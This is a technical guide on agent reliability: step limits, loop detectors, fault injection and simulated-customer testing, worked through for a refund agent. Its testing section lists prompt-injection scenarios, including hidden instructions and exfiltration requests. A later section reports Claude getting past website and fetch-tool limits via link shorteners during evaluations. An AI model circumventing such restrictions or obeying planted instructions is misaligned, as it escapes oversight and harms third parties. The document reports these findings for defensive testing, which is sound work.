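Applying a limit to recorded runs shows what it would have saved. No new runs are needed because, as Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Done, But Still Working*, a rule that only ends a run can't change what happened before the stop. This reasoning no longer holds if the agent knows about the limit and adapts to it.

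Suppose an employee has to finish each good run that the limit cuts off, at a cost of $3. Failed runs need an employee with or without the limit.

| Limit | Percentile of successful runs | Good runs cut off | Model cost saved | Saving after paying employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82nd | 32 | $17.03 | −$78.97 |
| 12 | 93rd | 12 | $14.49 | −$21.51 |
| 16 | 98th | 3 | $12.81 | $3.81 |
| 30 | 100th | 0 | $8.73 | $8.73 |

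A limit of 12, the 93rd percentile, costs the shop more than it saves. Of the four limits, 30 is the best. Lowering it to 16 would save money only if a lost run cost less than $1.36. The accounting agent spent about $3.30 per call, so by the same calculation, a much lower limit could be better for an agent like that.

Caching would shrink the savings. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the cost of recorded coding runs rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. In the example, doubling the steps from 30 to 60 multiplies the cost by 3.6.

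The sample is also small. None of the 200 runs succeeded after step 30, but the true share of runs that do could be as high as 1.5% (when no cases are observed, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). With 10,000 refunds a month, the limit could cut off up to 150 runs that would have succeeded. The shop should therefore add some margin to the limit and, after release, read the traces of runs that reach it.

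### Success at different budgets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, capped the number of tool calls for agents that searched the web, served retail customers or repaired software. *PANINI-DR* (2026) varied the number of turns allowed to an agent that researches difficult questions. Nabi and colleagues capped tokens, at levels that allowed about one, two or four attempts at a repair.

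| Source | Task | Budgets | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Software repair, 500 tasks | 50, 60, 70 calls | 36.8%, 53.2%, 63.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Retail customer service, 114 tasks | 10, 30, 50 calls | 47.8%, 59.0%, 59.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Web search, 1,266 questions | 30, 50, 100 calls per tool | 10.5%, 12.4%, 12.6% |
| Nabi and colleagues | Repair of small programs, 18 tasks | 1, 2, 4 attempts | 63.0%, 70.8%, 82.4% |
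| *PANINI-DR* | Research, 150 questions | 20, 50, 80 turns | 73.3%, 74.7%, 76.0% |

The retail tasks are the closest to the refund agent's work. Under the two higher limits, the agent made fewer than seven calls on average, yet a limit of ten lowered its success rate by 11 points. The average is a poor basis for setting a limit because a minority of cases need many more calls.

In software repair, ten extra calls raised success by 16 points because the limit of 50 was close to what a typical task needed. For web search, raising the limit from 50 calls to 100 made little difference, since fewer than 1% of runs reached 50. The research agent used 2.8 times as many prompt tokens at 80 turns as at 20. It answered 14 more questions correctly but got 10 wrong that it had answered correctly at 20 turns, which suggests that much of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

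### The case for low limits and the case for high ones

Low limits make sense if failed runs are long and the agent doesn't notice that it is failing, and both are often true. In most task types of *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering work, failed runs took 1.7 to 4 times as many turns as successful ones, and agents rarely declared failure when they made no progress. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found a smaller gap for two coding agents, whose failed runs were 13% to 83% longer.

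In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each turn whether the task was still feasible. On runs that later failed, the models still answered yes more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used.

A tight cap can also greatly reduce the tokens used per solved task. On their main set of 136 repair tasks, Nabi and colleagues found that a cap of about two attempts cut this figure from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of runs that solved the task fell from 73.5% to 53.5%. That could suit a company with far more bugs than it has the budget to fix, but it would not suit the shop, which has to deal with every complaint.

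Low limits save little when failed runs are short. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), where coding agents keep building on their own earlier work, passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time budget. In about half of the failed steps, the agent reported the work as complete, and raising or lowering the limit would do little to prevent that.

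The pattern also depends on the model. In *RoboARC* (2026), a set of physical puzzles for robots, three models used up the budget in 82% to 94% of their failed runs. Three others, including Opus 5.5, did so in 1% to 14% of theirs and mostly gave up instead. A team that changes its agent's model should therefore measure run lengths again.

Some systems compromise by extending the limit. *EET* (2026) describes a method by Gao and Peng that sets a coding agent's first limit at the 25th percentile of observed run lengths and grants one extension, to the 50th. By the refund agent's figures, even the 50th percentile would cut off nearly half of the successful runs, so the shop would have to set both limits much higher.

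Evidence that the work is finished can be a better reason to stop than a step count. Yang and colleagues found that one coding agent ran 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed, and in at least 80% of these runs it submitted the code it already had. Stopping once the same code had passed twice saved 23% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1 point in a repeat experiment, although the experiment couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. The refund agent's run could similarly end once the payment service has confirmed the refund and the email has gone out.

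### Telling the agent its budget

An agent that is told its limit might skip low-value steps and finish in time. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a short message after every tool result with the number of calls used and remaining. With a limit of 50 calls, the software-repair agent's success rate rose from 36.8% to 55.4%, and with a limit of ten, the retail agent's rose from 47.8% to 55.5%.

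Nabi and colleagues got a different result from an experiment in which all capped agents had the same token limit. Some prompts stated the limit, some had no extra sentence, and some had a placebo, a neutral sentence about the task being part of a batch of evaluations.

| Prompt under the same cap | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No extra sentence | 53.5% |
| Budget stated | 57.9% |
| Neutral sentence | 60.7% |

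Without the placebo for comparison, stating the budget would have looked like a gain of 4.4 points. A countdown after each turn also did no better than a neutral message in the same place.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a placebo message, so part of their gain may come from adding any regular message. Their retail agent improved by 4 points even with a limit of 50 calls, which almost certainly didn't restrict it. But a gain of almost 19 points in software repair is hard to explain that way. The two set-ups also differ. An agent can count its tool calls and plan around them, but it can't easily tell how many tokens it has used, and an agent with enough budget for two attempts has little need to plan.

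Negotiation experiments fit this explanation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents with a limit of five to nine turns reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, but they did poorly when the limit was a length of time. So if the shop tells its agent about a limit, it should give the number of steps left rather than the dollars or seconds left. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) offers a possible schedule, with an update after each tenth of the budget and an instruction to finish at nine tenths.

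Such messages are worth testing because they cost almost nothing, but the test should include a neutral message as a control.

### Predicting that a run will fail

A runtime can stop a run that looks likely to fail before it reaches a limit. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping as soon as the model classified the task as impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model.

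Other teams train a separate monitor. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) sets the monitor's alarm according to the share of successful runs it may wrongly abort. With that share at 5%, the system used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026).

A monitor may learn only which tasks are hard. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) explains that stopping a hard task after 20,000 tokens is worse than declining it at the start, before it has used any. Accuracy also varies by field. The monitor in *Divergent Paths* (2026) could stop 45% of customer-service runs early and was right about 84% of them, but on a medical benchmark its accuracy was close to chance.

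### Signs that an agent is stuck

A stuck-agent detector is simpler. An ordinary program can check the steps so far for repetition or a lack of progress without using a model, but either sign can have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | In the refund agent | Harmless case that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | `get_order` for order 4471, again and again | Checking whether a pending refund has completed |
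| Repeated state | A draft email changes and then returns to its earlier wording | Undoing a mistake |
| Recurring error | `issue_refund` keeps rejecting the amount | A short outage at the payment service |
| Alternating actions | `get_order`, `check_policy`, `get_order`, `check_policy` | Looking up several orders and the rule for each |
| No progress | Six steps that add nothing to the case | Reading a long document before acting |

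Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a detector for the first and third signs. After five identical calls in a row, their runtime reminds the model to try something else. After eight identical *failing* calls in a row, it ends the run. It also caps each run at 300 steps. These are one team's settings for coding agents, and the team didn't test other thresholds.

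*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* also compared each model's written reasoning from one step to the next and counted it as stagnant when consecutive texts overlapped by more than 75%. This flagged 55.3% of one model's samples and 3.6% of another's, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

### One detector and three runs

The detector below uses a window of six steps and a threshold of three repeats.

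```
after each step:
    call = fingerprint of tool, arguments and result
    progress = number of entries in the case file

    if call occurred 3 or more times in the last 6 steps:
        report "repeating"
    if progress has not risen in the last 6 steps:
        report "no progress"
```

The case file is a list that the runtime keeps for each complaint. The runtime adds an entry when the agent obtains a complete order record, a policy decision, a refund number or confirmation that an email was sent. It doesn't add another entry if the agent obtains the same record again.

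| Run | Repetition test | Progress test |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine loop: `get_order` with `4471` returns the same record without a price | Reports at step 3 | Would report at step 6 |
| Polling: `get_order` shows "refund pending" until the payment completes | False alarm at the third check | Would give a false alarm at the sixth |
| Varied loop: `get_order` with `4471`, `#4471`, `order 4471` and so on, always without a price | Never reports | Reports at step 6 |

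Counting repeated calls that return the same result easily catches an agent stuck in a loop, but it also flags an agent that is correctly polling for a payment to complete. Raising the threshold only delays the false alarm. A better solution is to put the waiting inside the tool, which could check the payment every 30 seconds for up to ten minutes and then return one result. The wait then takes one step, needs no extra model calls and has its own timeout.

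The repetition test misses the varied loop because each change in the arguments produces a new fingerprint. Fan and colleagues' detector would miss it too, since any change ends the streak. Removing punctuation before computing the fingerprint would catch `#4471`, but not an agent like the accounting agent, which tried a different correction each time. The progress test catches such a loop because it checks only what the calls achieved.

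That test depends on a good measure of progress. If the shop counted only refunds and emails, the run with the four complaints would trigger a false alarm at step 6, because the agent spent its first eight steps looking up orders and rules. Each of those steps adds an entry to the case file, so counting entries avoids the false alarm. Neither test can detect that the agent refunds the wrong amount for the lamps.

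To choose the window and threshold, the engineers can run the detector over their recorded traces and count how many successful runs it would have stopped. They will probably find some, since successful agents repeat themselves too. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a cost controller for coding agents, can misclassify a difficult but productive task as a failure loop, so it redirects the agent before stopping it. The refund runtime could do the same by adding a message to redirect the agent at the detector's first report and passing the case to an employee at the second.

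### Why the detector still needs a hard limit

Some loops escape both tests. If the agent cycles through three different calls, each appears only twice in six steps, so the repetition test misses the loop. A longer window catches longer cycles, but any window will miss some. The progress test can fail if its measure keeps rising when the agent is making no real progress. The two agents that answered each other's posts for nine days wrote something new each time, so a count of messages would have shown steady progress. A step limit ends all of these runs, even when neither test detects the loop.

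The limit, by contrast, applies equally to stuck runs and long ones, so on its own it has to be either low enough to cut off good runs or high enough to let stuck ones waste money. In the worked example, a stuck run costs 56 cents if only the limit of 30 stops it and about 4 cents if the detector stops it at step 6. With the detector, the shop can set the limit at 30 instead of 12, so slow refunds that would have succeeded can finish.

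## How are failures simulated before release?

Engineers injected faults into ordinary software long before they built AI agents. Chaos engineering extends fault injection to whole running systems. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, an early example, switched off the company's servers at random to check that the service kept working.

A chaos experiment starts from a written expectation, such as "if one server goes down, customers can still pay". Engineers then introduce one fault and compare the result with the expectation and a normal run. AWS's agent guidance page *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* describes an experiment without written criteria as only an interesting demo.

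Iannillo (2025) points out in *ChaosLLM* that tools like Chaos Monkey break machines and network links without regard to an agent's control flow. The shop's engineers need to control which call fails, how and for how long, so that they can test whether the refund agent retries, hands the case over or guesses a price.

### Kinds of fault

Faults can come from anything the agent depends on. A loud fault returns an explicit error, while a quiet fault returns a well-formed but wrong result. The refund agent works alone, so the rows on memory and other agents would apply to a larger version of it.

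| Place | Loud fault | Quiet fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` returns a timeout error | `get_order` returns last week's record |
| Model | The provider rejects a call because of heavy traffic | The closing message gives a refund number that doesn't exist |
| Memory | The runtime can't load the customer's earlier messages | It loads another customer's messages |
| Another agent | The fraud agent reports that it has crashed | The fraud agent's warning arrives with its last sentence missing |
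| User | The customer's reply fails to arrive | The customer gives the wrong order number |

AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* adds a type of failure that it says teams often miss, caused by a change in how the business operates. For example, the finance department might start approving every refund by hand. `issue_refund` still accepts the request and every component responds normally, but the $40 refund waits in a queue while the agent tells the customer it is on its way.

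How long a simulated fault lasts determines how the agent should respond. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) treats timeouts, network errors and locked databases as temporary. Each retry has a 50% chance of succeeding, so two retries would clear the fault 75% of the time. The paper's other six faults, including missing files and denied permissions, persist through every retry, so the agent has to find another route or report the problem.

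A team that tests only permanent faults won't find out whether its retries work. Iannillo's injected faults all lasted for the whole run, and Iannillo names temporary faults as a priority for future work.

### Wrapping a tool

The simplest way to inject a fault is to put a few lines of code around a tool. The wrapper counts calls and interferes with the chosen one:

```
wrapped_tool(arguments):
    count = count + 1
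    if count is not the chosen call: return tool(arguments)
    if the fault comes before the call: return an error
    result = tool(arguments)
    return the result after applying the fault
```

ChaosLLM simulates failures without changing the agent or the tool. It can make a tool reject a call immediately, respond late, never respond, or return a wrong answer. The wrong answer may be obvious nonsense or a slightly altered number, such as $41 instead of $40.

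A simulated timeout on `issue_refund` can come before or after the real call, and the agent sees the same error text either way. If the wrapper returns the error without calling the payment service, no money moves and a retry is safe. If it calls the service first and then returns the error, the refund has gone through and a retry may pay the customer twice.

*Chaos Testing*, part of the documentation for AWS's open-source agent framework Strands Agents, describes a plugin that simulates tool faults. Four of the faults cancel the call and return an error. Three others let the tool run and then shorten text, remove fields or replace values in the result. The plugin can run every test case with each fault and once without any, so ten test cases and six faults produce 70 runs. The documentation also recommends comparing token use with the fault-free baseline, since a sharp rise suggests repeated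 retries and a sharp fall suggests that the agent gives up too early.

The plugin has several limits:

- Its timeout cancels the call, so it can't simulate a payment that goes through before the error.
- Each tool can have only one fault per test case, so `get_order` can't time out and then return a wrong record.
- It removes fields at random, so a test of the missing price may remove the order date instead.
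- Its model faults never alter tool calls, so they can't make the model request a $400 refund to test the payment code.

A custom wrapper could handle the first three cases, and a stub in place of the model could handle the fourth.

Wrapping makes the fault repeatable at a given call, but the agent may never make that call. In 118 of 2,100 runs with planned faults, the agents tested by Kaynar and colleagues never made the targeted call. In Iannillo's tests of tools that hang, every correct answer came from an agent that hadn't used the blocked tool. The trace should therefore show whether the fault occurred. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds the fault's type and the rule that triggered it to the affected OpenTelemetry span. An engineer can then compare the span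 with its counterpart from a normal run.

### Putting a proxy between agent and service

A wrapper runs inside the agent's program, so it bypasses the code that opens connections, waits for answers and resends requests. A proxy tests that code too, because it is a separate program that receives the agent's requests and forwards them to the real service. It can delay a response, damage it or replace it with an error.

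AgentBreak is an open-source proxy for traffic to model providers and MCP servers. Engineers point the agent at the proxy's address without changing the agent's code. A short file lists what to disrupt, which fault to use and when. The example in the documentation delays 30% of model calls by two to five seconds.

A random schedule of failures resembles real outages but makes individual runs hard to compare. The kettle refund needs five model calls, so if each call has a 30% chance of delay, about 17% of runs would have no delay (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A fixed rule, such as making the third call fail, is better for checking a particular repair.

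AgentBreak adds 5 points when an agent recovers, and deducts 12 when it gives up after one failure and 10 for a suspected loop, such as 20 identical retries. This scoring suits temporary faults. If a payment service permanently denies access, a refund agent should give up and hand the case to an employee, but it could lose more points for doing so than an agent stuck in a loop.

The documentation's sample for automated builds sends ten requests straight to the proxy from the command line, with no agent involved, and fails the build if the score is below 60. According to the documentation, such a run can only confirm that the faults occur. A team should replace those requests with runs of its own agent.

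As of version 0.4.6, from April 2026, simulating mismatched data formats and poisoned tool responses was still on AgentBreak's roadmap. A proxy like this also can't inject faults into tools whose traffic doesn't pass through it. If `get_order` is an ordinary function that queries the shop's database directly, simulating its faults requires a wrapper around the function.

Testers can use real components to produce some faults. Kaynar and colleagues removed the read permission from a file before the run, so the operating system itself refused access, and they used a local web server to return real error codes. The agent then receives the exact message it would receive in use, which an engineer writing a fake error might get wrong.

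### Replaying a recording with one change

Agents vary from run to run, so it can be hard to tell which differences a fault caused, even if the fault is repeatable. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average, though the median increase was 14 seconds. They attribute the extra time to delays cascading through later steps. But a delay doesn't change the text the agents read, so ordinary variation between runs may account for much of the difference.

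Recorded tool responses remove one source of variation. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe an open-source workbench for agents that reach their tools through MCP. It tests a fault and a possible remedy in four steps:

1. The agent performs a task with working tools. AgentCheck records each response together with the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call.
2. The agent performs the task again. AgentCheck answers matching calls from the recording but changes one response. If the agent reacts to the fault by making a call that isn't in the recording, that call goes to the live tool.
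3. The developer adds a remedy, such as a wrapper that retries failed calls.
4. The agent runs once more against the same fault. AgentCheck confirms the fix if every check that failed in step 2 now passes.

For the refund agent, the engineers could record the kettle run, change the first result of `get_order` to a timeout, watch the agent invent a price, add a retry and repeat the run. As with any replay, a fix confirmed once may have passed by luck. The verdict also depends only on the checks that failed before, so a fix that solved the timeout but broke something else could still count as confirmed.

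AgentCheck comes with 120 test scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The last column gives the average number passed by five agents.

| Fault | What the agent must do to pass | Passed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Report it and invent no result | 8.6 |
| Service error | Report it and invent no value | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | Report it and attempt no workaround | 8.8 |
| Renamed or missing field | Notice the mismatch | 10.0 |
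| Stale data | Warn that the data may be out of date | 5.0 |
| Contradictory results | Report the conflict instead of choosing one | 5.2 |
| Answer to a different question | Notice that it doesn't fit | 4.6 |
| Empty result without an error | Treat it as missing data, not as a "no" | 4.2 |
| Hidden instruction in a result | Ignore it | 10.0 |
| Hidden instruction in a tool's description | Ignore it | 9.2 |
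| False claim in a result | Not repeat it | 9.8 |
| Instruction to send data to an attacker | Not contact the attacker's address | 7.8 |

Fixed rules in ordinary code determine whether a run passes. A judge model adds labels, such as whether the agent detected the fault, but these labels don't affect the result.

DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 105 of the 120 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 in each of two set-ups, GPT-4.1 mini passed 89 and Llama 3.3 70B passed 77. Most of these models are well behind the current best, so their scores matter less than where they failed. Every agent did worst on the four faults in the middle of the table, which return bad data without an error. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. The result included the year, but three of the five agents presented the old figure as current.

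### Why retries cured timeouts but not stale data

Mazumder and Lia tried several remedies on the Llama agent, the weakest of the five. Automatic retries raised its passes on timeouts from three out of ten to all ten, but its passes on stale data fell from four to three.

The difference arises because AgentCheck changes only one numbered call and the wrapper retries only after an error. When that call returns a timeout, the wrapper calls the tool again and gets the real response. A stale record arrives without an error, so the wrapper passes it to the model without making the second call that would have returned the current record.

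The same mechanism probably explains why retries also raised the number of passes on denied permissions from three to ten. The permission error in AgentCheck disappears on the second call, but in a real service it usually lasts until someone grants access, so this result is weak evidence of how the agent would behave there. A better test would repeat the error on every call.

To deal with stale data, a program has to check the content of the result. The shop's runtime could reject any order record more than an hour old and request a new one. To detect contradictions, it would have to compare the results of several calls.

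Small differences in these scores may not be reliable. A repeat of 36 scenarios gave identical results, but the Llama agent without any remedy passed eight of the ten service-error scenarios in the main comparison and only five in the remedy experiment. Remedies can interfere with each other. The agent passed ten timeout scenarios with retries alone, but only six with all the remedies switched on.

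AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, so it doesn't show how an agent handles a timeout followed by a stale record. The recording in step 1 also makes real tool calls. For the refund agent, that would include a real $40 payment, so Mazumder and Lia intend live comparisons only for read-only tools or isolated copies.

### Simulating customers and whole environments

A recorded customer message is enough to test the kettle refund, because the agent never asks a question. If the agent asks for a photograph or a missing order number, someone has to answer, and many teams use another language model to play the customer.

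*τ-bench* (2024) is the best-known test of this kind. It gives the agent a database of orders or flight bookings, tools to read and change it, and a policy to follow. A simulated customer receives private instructions about what to ask for and sees only the conversation, not the agent's tool calls. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

After each conversation, a program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer the required facts. In one retail task, the agent has to return a particular item for a refund to a particular card, make no other change to the database, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It may look up records in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can also act on the environment.

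A shop can build its own simulation. *VISTA* (2026) gives each simulated customer a profile, a goal and background knowledge. Its stand-in services use data formats from the real database and the error messages that real users would see. The conversation needs hard limits, as does any exchange between two models. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) limits the simulated customer to ten follow-up messages and separately caps the agent's actions.

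In a simulated environment, every run can have the same starting database and correct outcome, but the conversation still varies and may differ from conversations with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for humans in agent tests, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured differences between simulated and human users on all 165 τ-bench tasks. For example, if a simulated customer states the order number clearly in the first message, the test may not reveal that the agent has trouble with vague complaints.

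τ-bench's standard tasks also assume that the tools work. To test failures, engineers have to add faults to the environment, for instance by wrapping `issue_refund` while a simulated customer keeps asking where the money is.

### A test plan for the refund agent

Without faults, the kettle refund ends with one payment of $40 and one email. The plan below shows what should happen when something goes wrong. "Hand over" means putting the case in the employees' queue.

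| Fault | Expected behaviour | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` times out once | Try again and finish normally | One $40 refund, one email, no more than seven steps |
| `get_order` always omits the price | Hand over | No refund, case in the queue |
| `get_order` returns order 4417 instead of 4471, once | Notice the wrong number and look again | One $40 refund for 4471, none for 4417 |
| `check_policy` always returns an empty result | Hand over, since no rule is neither a yes nor a no | No refund, case in the queue, no email refusing a refund |
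| `issue_refund` always denies permission | Hand over and explain the delay | No refund, at most two attempts, no email saying the money was sent |
| `issue_refund` pays and then times out, once | Check the payment before trying again | Exactly one $40 refund |
| The customer gives another customer's order number | Ask for confirmation or hand over | No refund and no details of the other order in any message |
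| A stub in place of the model requests `get_order` at every step | The runtime stops the run | No model call after step 30, stop reason `step_limit`, case in the queue |

The last test uses a stub because a real model might stop by itself before reaching the limit. The engineers switch off the stuck-agent detector for the same reason. They can then repeat the test with the detector on, and the run should end much sooner.

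Most of the pass rules refer to the stand-in payment service, the queue and the messages the agent sent, an approach *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) recommends. A program can count refunds and emails. Rules about what an email says are harder to automate, so a person should read those emails if the test set is small.

*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and outcome can still differ in what the agent could have known. For example, after `get_order` returns the wrong order, a later tool result may expose the mistake before the refund, after it or never. The engineers should also keep the later tool results the same across runs, or at least record them.

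Each test with a real model needs several runs. Running each of the seven such tests ten times, plus ten runs without faults, makes 80 runs. At about three cents for a five-step run, they would cost around $2.40, although longer runs would cost more. AWS recommends blocking a release when such tests fail, repeating them at least monthly, and adding a new test after each incident in production.

### Keeping tests away from real systems

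These tests are safe only if the agent can't reach a real payment service, inbox or website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude submitted a form when it shouldn't have or worked around a restriction on a real website. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one case arose when the company had a model invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

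In some workarounds, Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool, so a restriction inside one tool is weak protection. The shop should run its tests on a network that blocks every outside address except the model provider's. The test environment should contain no real payment keys or customer addresses, so that a mistake in the network settings can't result in money or email being sent to anyone.

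The tools available inside the test environment also matter. Kaynar and colleagues gave each run a fresh directory, a local web server and a list of 24 permitted shell commands, including `python3`, which can open network connections unless something outside the program blocks them.

A fresh environment also prevents a refund left in the stand-in payment service from affecting the next run, as it could in a replay. Before the first run, the engineers can check the isolation with an ordinary script that tries to reach an outside website and the real payment service; both attempts should fail.

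## What do agents do when their tools fail?

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares how agents respond to loud faults, such as a timeout from `get_order`, and quiet ones, such as a $60 price for the $40 kettle.

Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a travel-booking service and a trading platform. Most of the 1,920 runs included one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. To create a wrong value, Kraishan typically changed a number by 20% to 60% or dropped an item from a list. A judge model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

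| Tool's response | Runs | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Agents reported a problem with more than a quarter of the correct results, so some of their reactions to wrong values were probably false alarms that happened to be right. Their scores on the three kinds of explicit error were within a point of each other, although these errors need different repairs, so agents seem to react to the error message itself.

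In the runs by Kaynar and colleagues, agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer 38% of the time when a tool returned truncated data, compared with 15% when the system denied access to a file. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

### Does the agent still finish the task?

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of each faulty run with that of a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. But two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so measured recovery would be about 63% even if a fault had no effect.

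Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly hurt performance, with a recovery rate of 39.9%. Timeouts, renamed parameters and wrong values all had recovery rates between 59% and 61%, within the normal variation between runs. Without the second fault-free run, a single timeout would have appeared to spoil 40% of tasks.

The result for wrong values can overstate recovery. If an agent only reads a wrong number and repeats it to the user, the final state of the environment doesn't change, so the run counts as recovered. The refund agent pays out the price it reads, so the same kind of fault would cost the shop money.

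After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault. Most of these were retries with different arguments. Only 0.8% to 1.8% of runs contained three identical calls in a row, so a detector that looks for identical calls would miss most of the repetition. Some of the repetition may be harmless, and Kraishan didn't measure how often agents repeat calls when there is no fault.

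### Do reasoning models cope better?

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates did not differ reliably between the two types.

Reasoning models may check results less carefully, or they may notice the problem in their private reasoning and change course without mentioning it. The judge would count the second case as not noticing, which would explain why these models seemed to notice less yet adapted more. Kaynar and colleagues graded final answers instead, and found that fabricated answers became 8.3 points more common when they removed the agents' written reasoning. That favours the second explanation, though the two experiments used different tasks and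 mostly different models.

### Tools that stay broken

Many real faults last until someone repairs them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The paper's proxy, MCP-Injector, can simulate faults for every MCP tool because they all use the same message format.

The researchers collected bug reports and code discussions from 1,774 public MCP server projects to find a realistic mix of faults. GPT-4o sorted 57,240 threads by type of failure and how long it lasted. Most described no failure, leaving 13,824 usable cases.

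| Failure | Share of cases | How MCP-Injector imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 71.2% | Returns an error message |
| Wrong content | 13.7% | Replaces about a third of the words |
| No response | 8.2% | Never answers |
| Wrong data type | 4.0% | Returns text as a number, for example |
| Long delay | 1.5% | Waits 30 seconds |
| Small mistake | 1.4% | Changes a character in about 8% of the words |

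Permanent faults made up 91.3% of the cases. People rarely file a bug report about an error that goes away by itself, so temporary faults are probably much more common in practice than this mix suggests. Iannillo and colleagues therefore describe it as a stress test.

The experiment consisted of 1,350 runs with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three runtimes. Each combination of model and runtime attempted each of 25 tasks nine times: three without the fault injector, three with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and three with faults. GPT-4o mini graded the results. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. About 93% of the runs with faults still finished, so a team that tracked only completion would have missed most of the drop in quality.

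This drop doesn't show how well the agents handled the faults. Once MCP-Injector selected a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to any tool, so in many runs no tool ever worked and a good score was hardly possible. Some sensible behaviour also scored badly. One agent scored zero after explaining that it couldn't reach the map search and offering to try another approach. Another converted units from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

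In the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined from one runtime, the model never worked out in its written reasoning whether an error was temporary or permanent. It usually guessed that its arguments were in the wrong format and tried again with a small change or a similar tool. In another runtime, an agent wrote after several refusals that it could stop, but it kept trying and never produced an answer.

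The runtime also affected how agents responded to a fault. Agents in a runtime that made a new plan each round switched to another tool 68% of the time. Agents built with OpenAI's kit or LangChain more often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. LangChain's scores fell the least, but the evidence for a real difference is weak, partly because the planning runtime made more calls and so had more faults.

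### Do larger or newer models cope better?

The larger gpt-oss model kept no greater share of its normal score under faults than the smaller one, and it finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%). The uncertainty is wide enough that either model could have a modest advantage. If every tool is broken, a better model also has little opportunity to perform better.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and breaks chosen tools. Three quarters of the tasks can also be completed with other tools. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success when the tools worked, but only 5 points in recovery from faults. The models come from several companies, so they differed in more than size.

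Stronger commercial models had trouble too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of ToolMaze tasks when all the tools worked and about 6% when one of them returned corrupted data.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6, the newest models in any of these studies, on database searches. The agents had to count the records that matched several conditions, but the database silently mishandled the request, for example by ignoring one condition. The GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 70.2% of these runs, compared with 74.0% for seven open-weight models.

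There appears to be no published test of this kind on GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. These models may well be better at spotting an absurd value. The wrong counts are harder to catch because nothing in the tool's response reveals the error, so even a very capable model would have to think to check them with extra queries.

### Faults in the model's own replies

The connection to the model can also fail. AgentChaos, an open-source tool, alters the model provider's replies before the agent's program receives them. It can replace a reply with an error, delay it, empty it, garble it or cut it off at 30% of its length.

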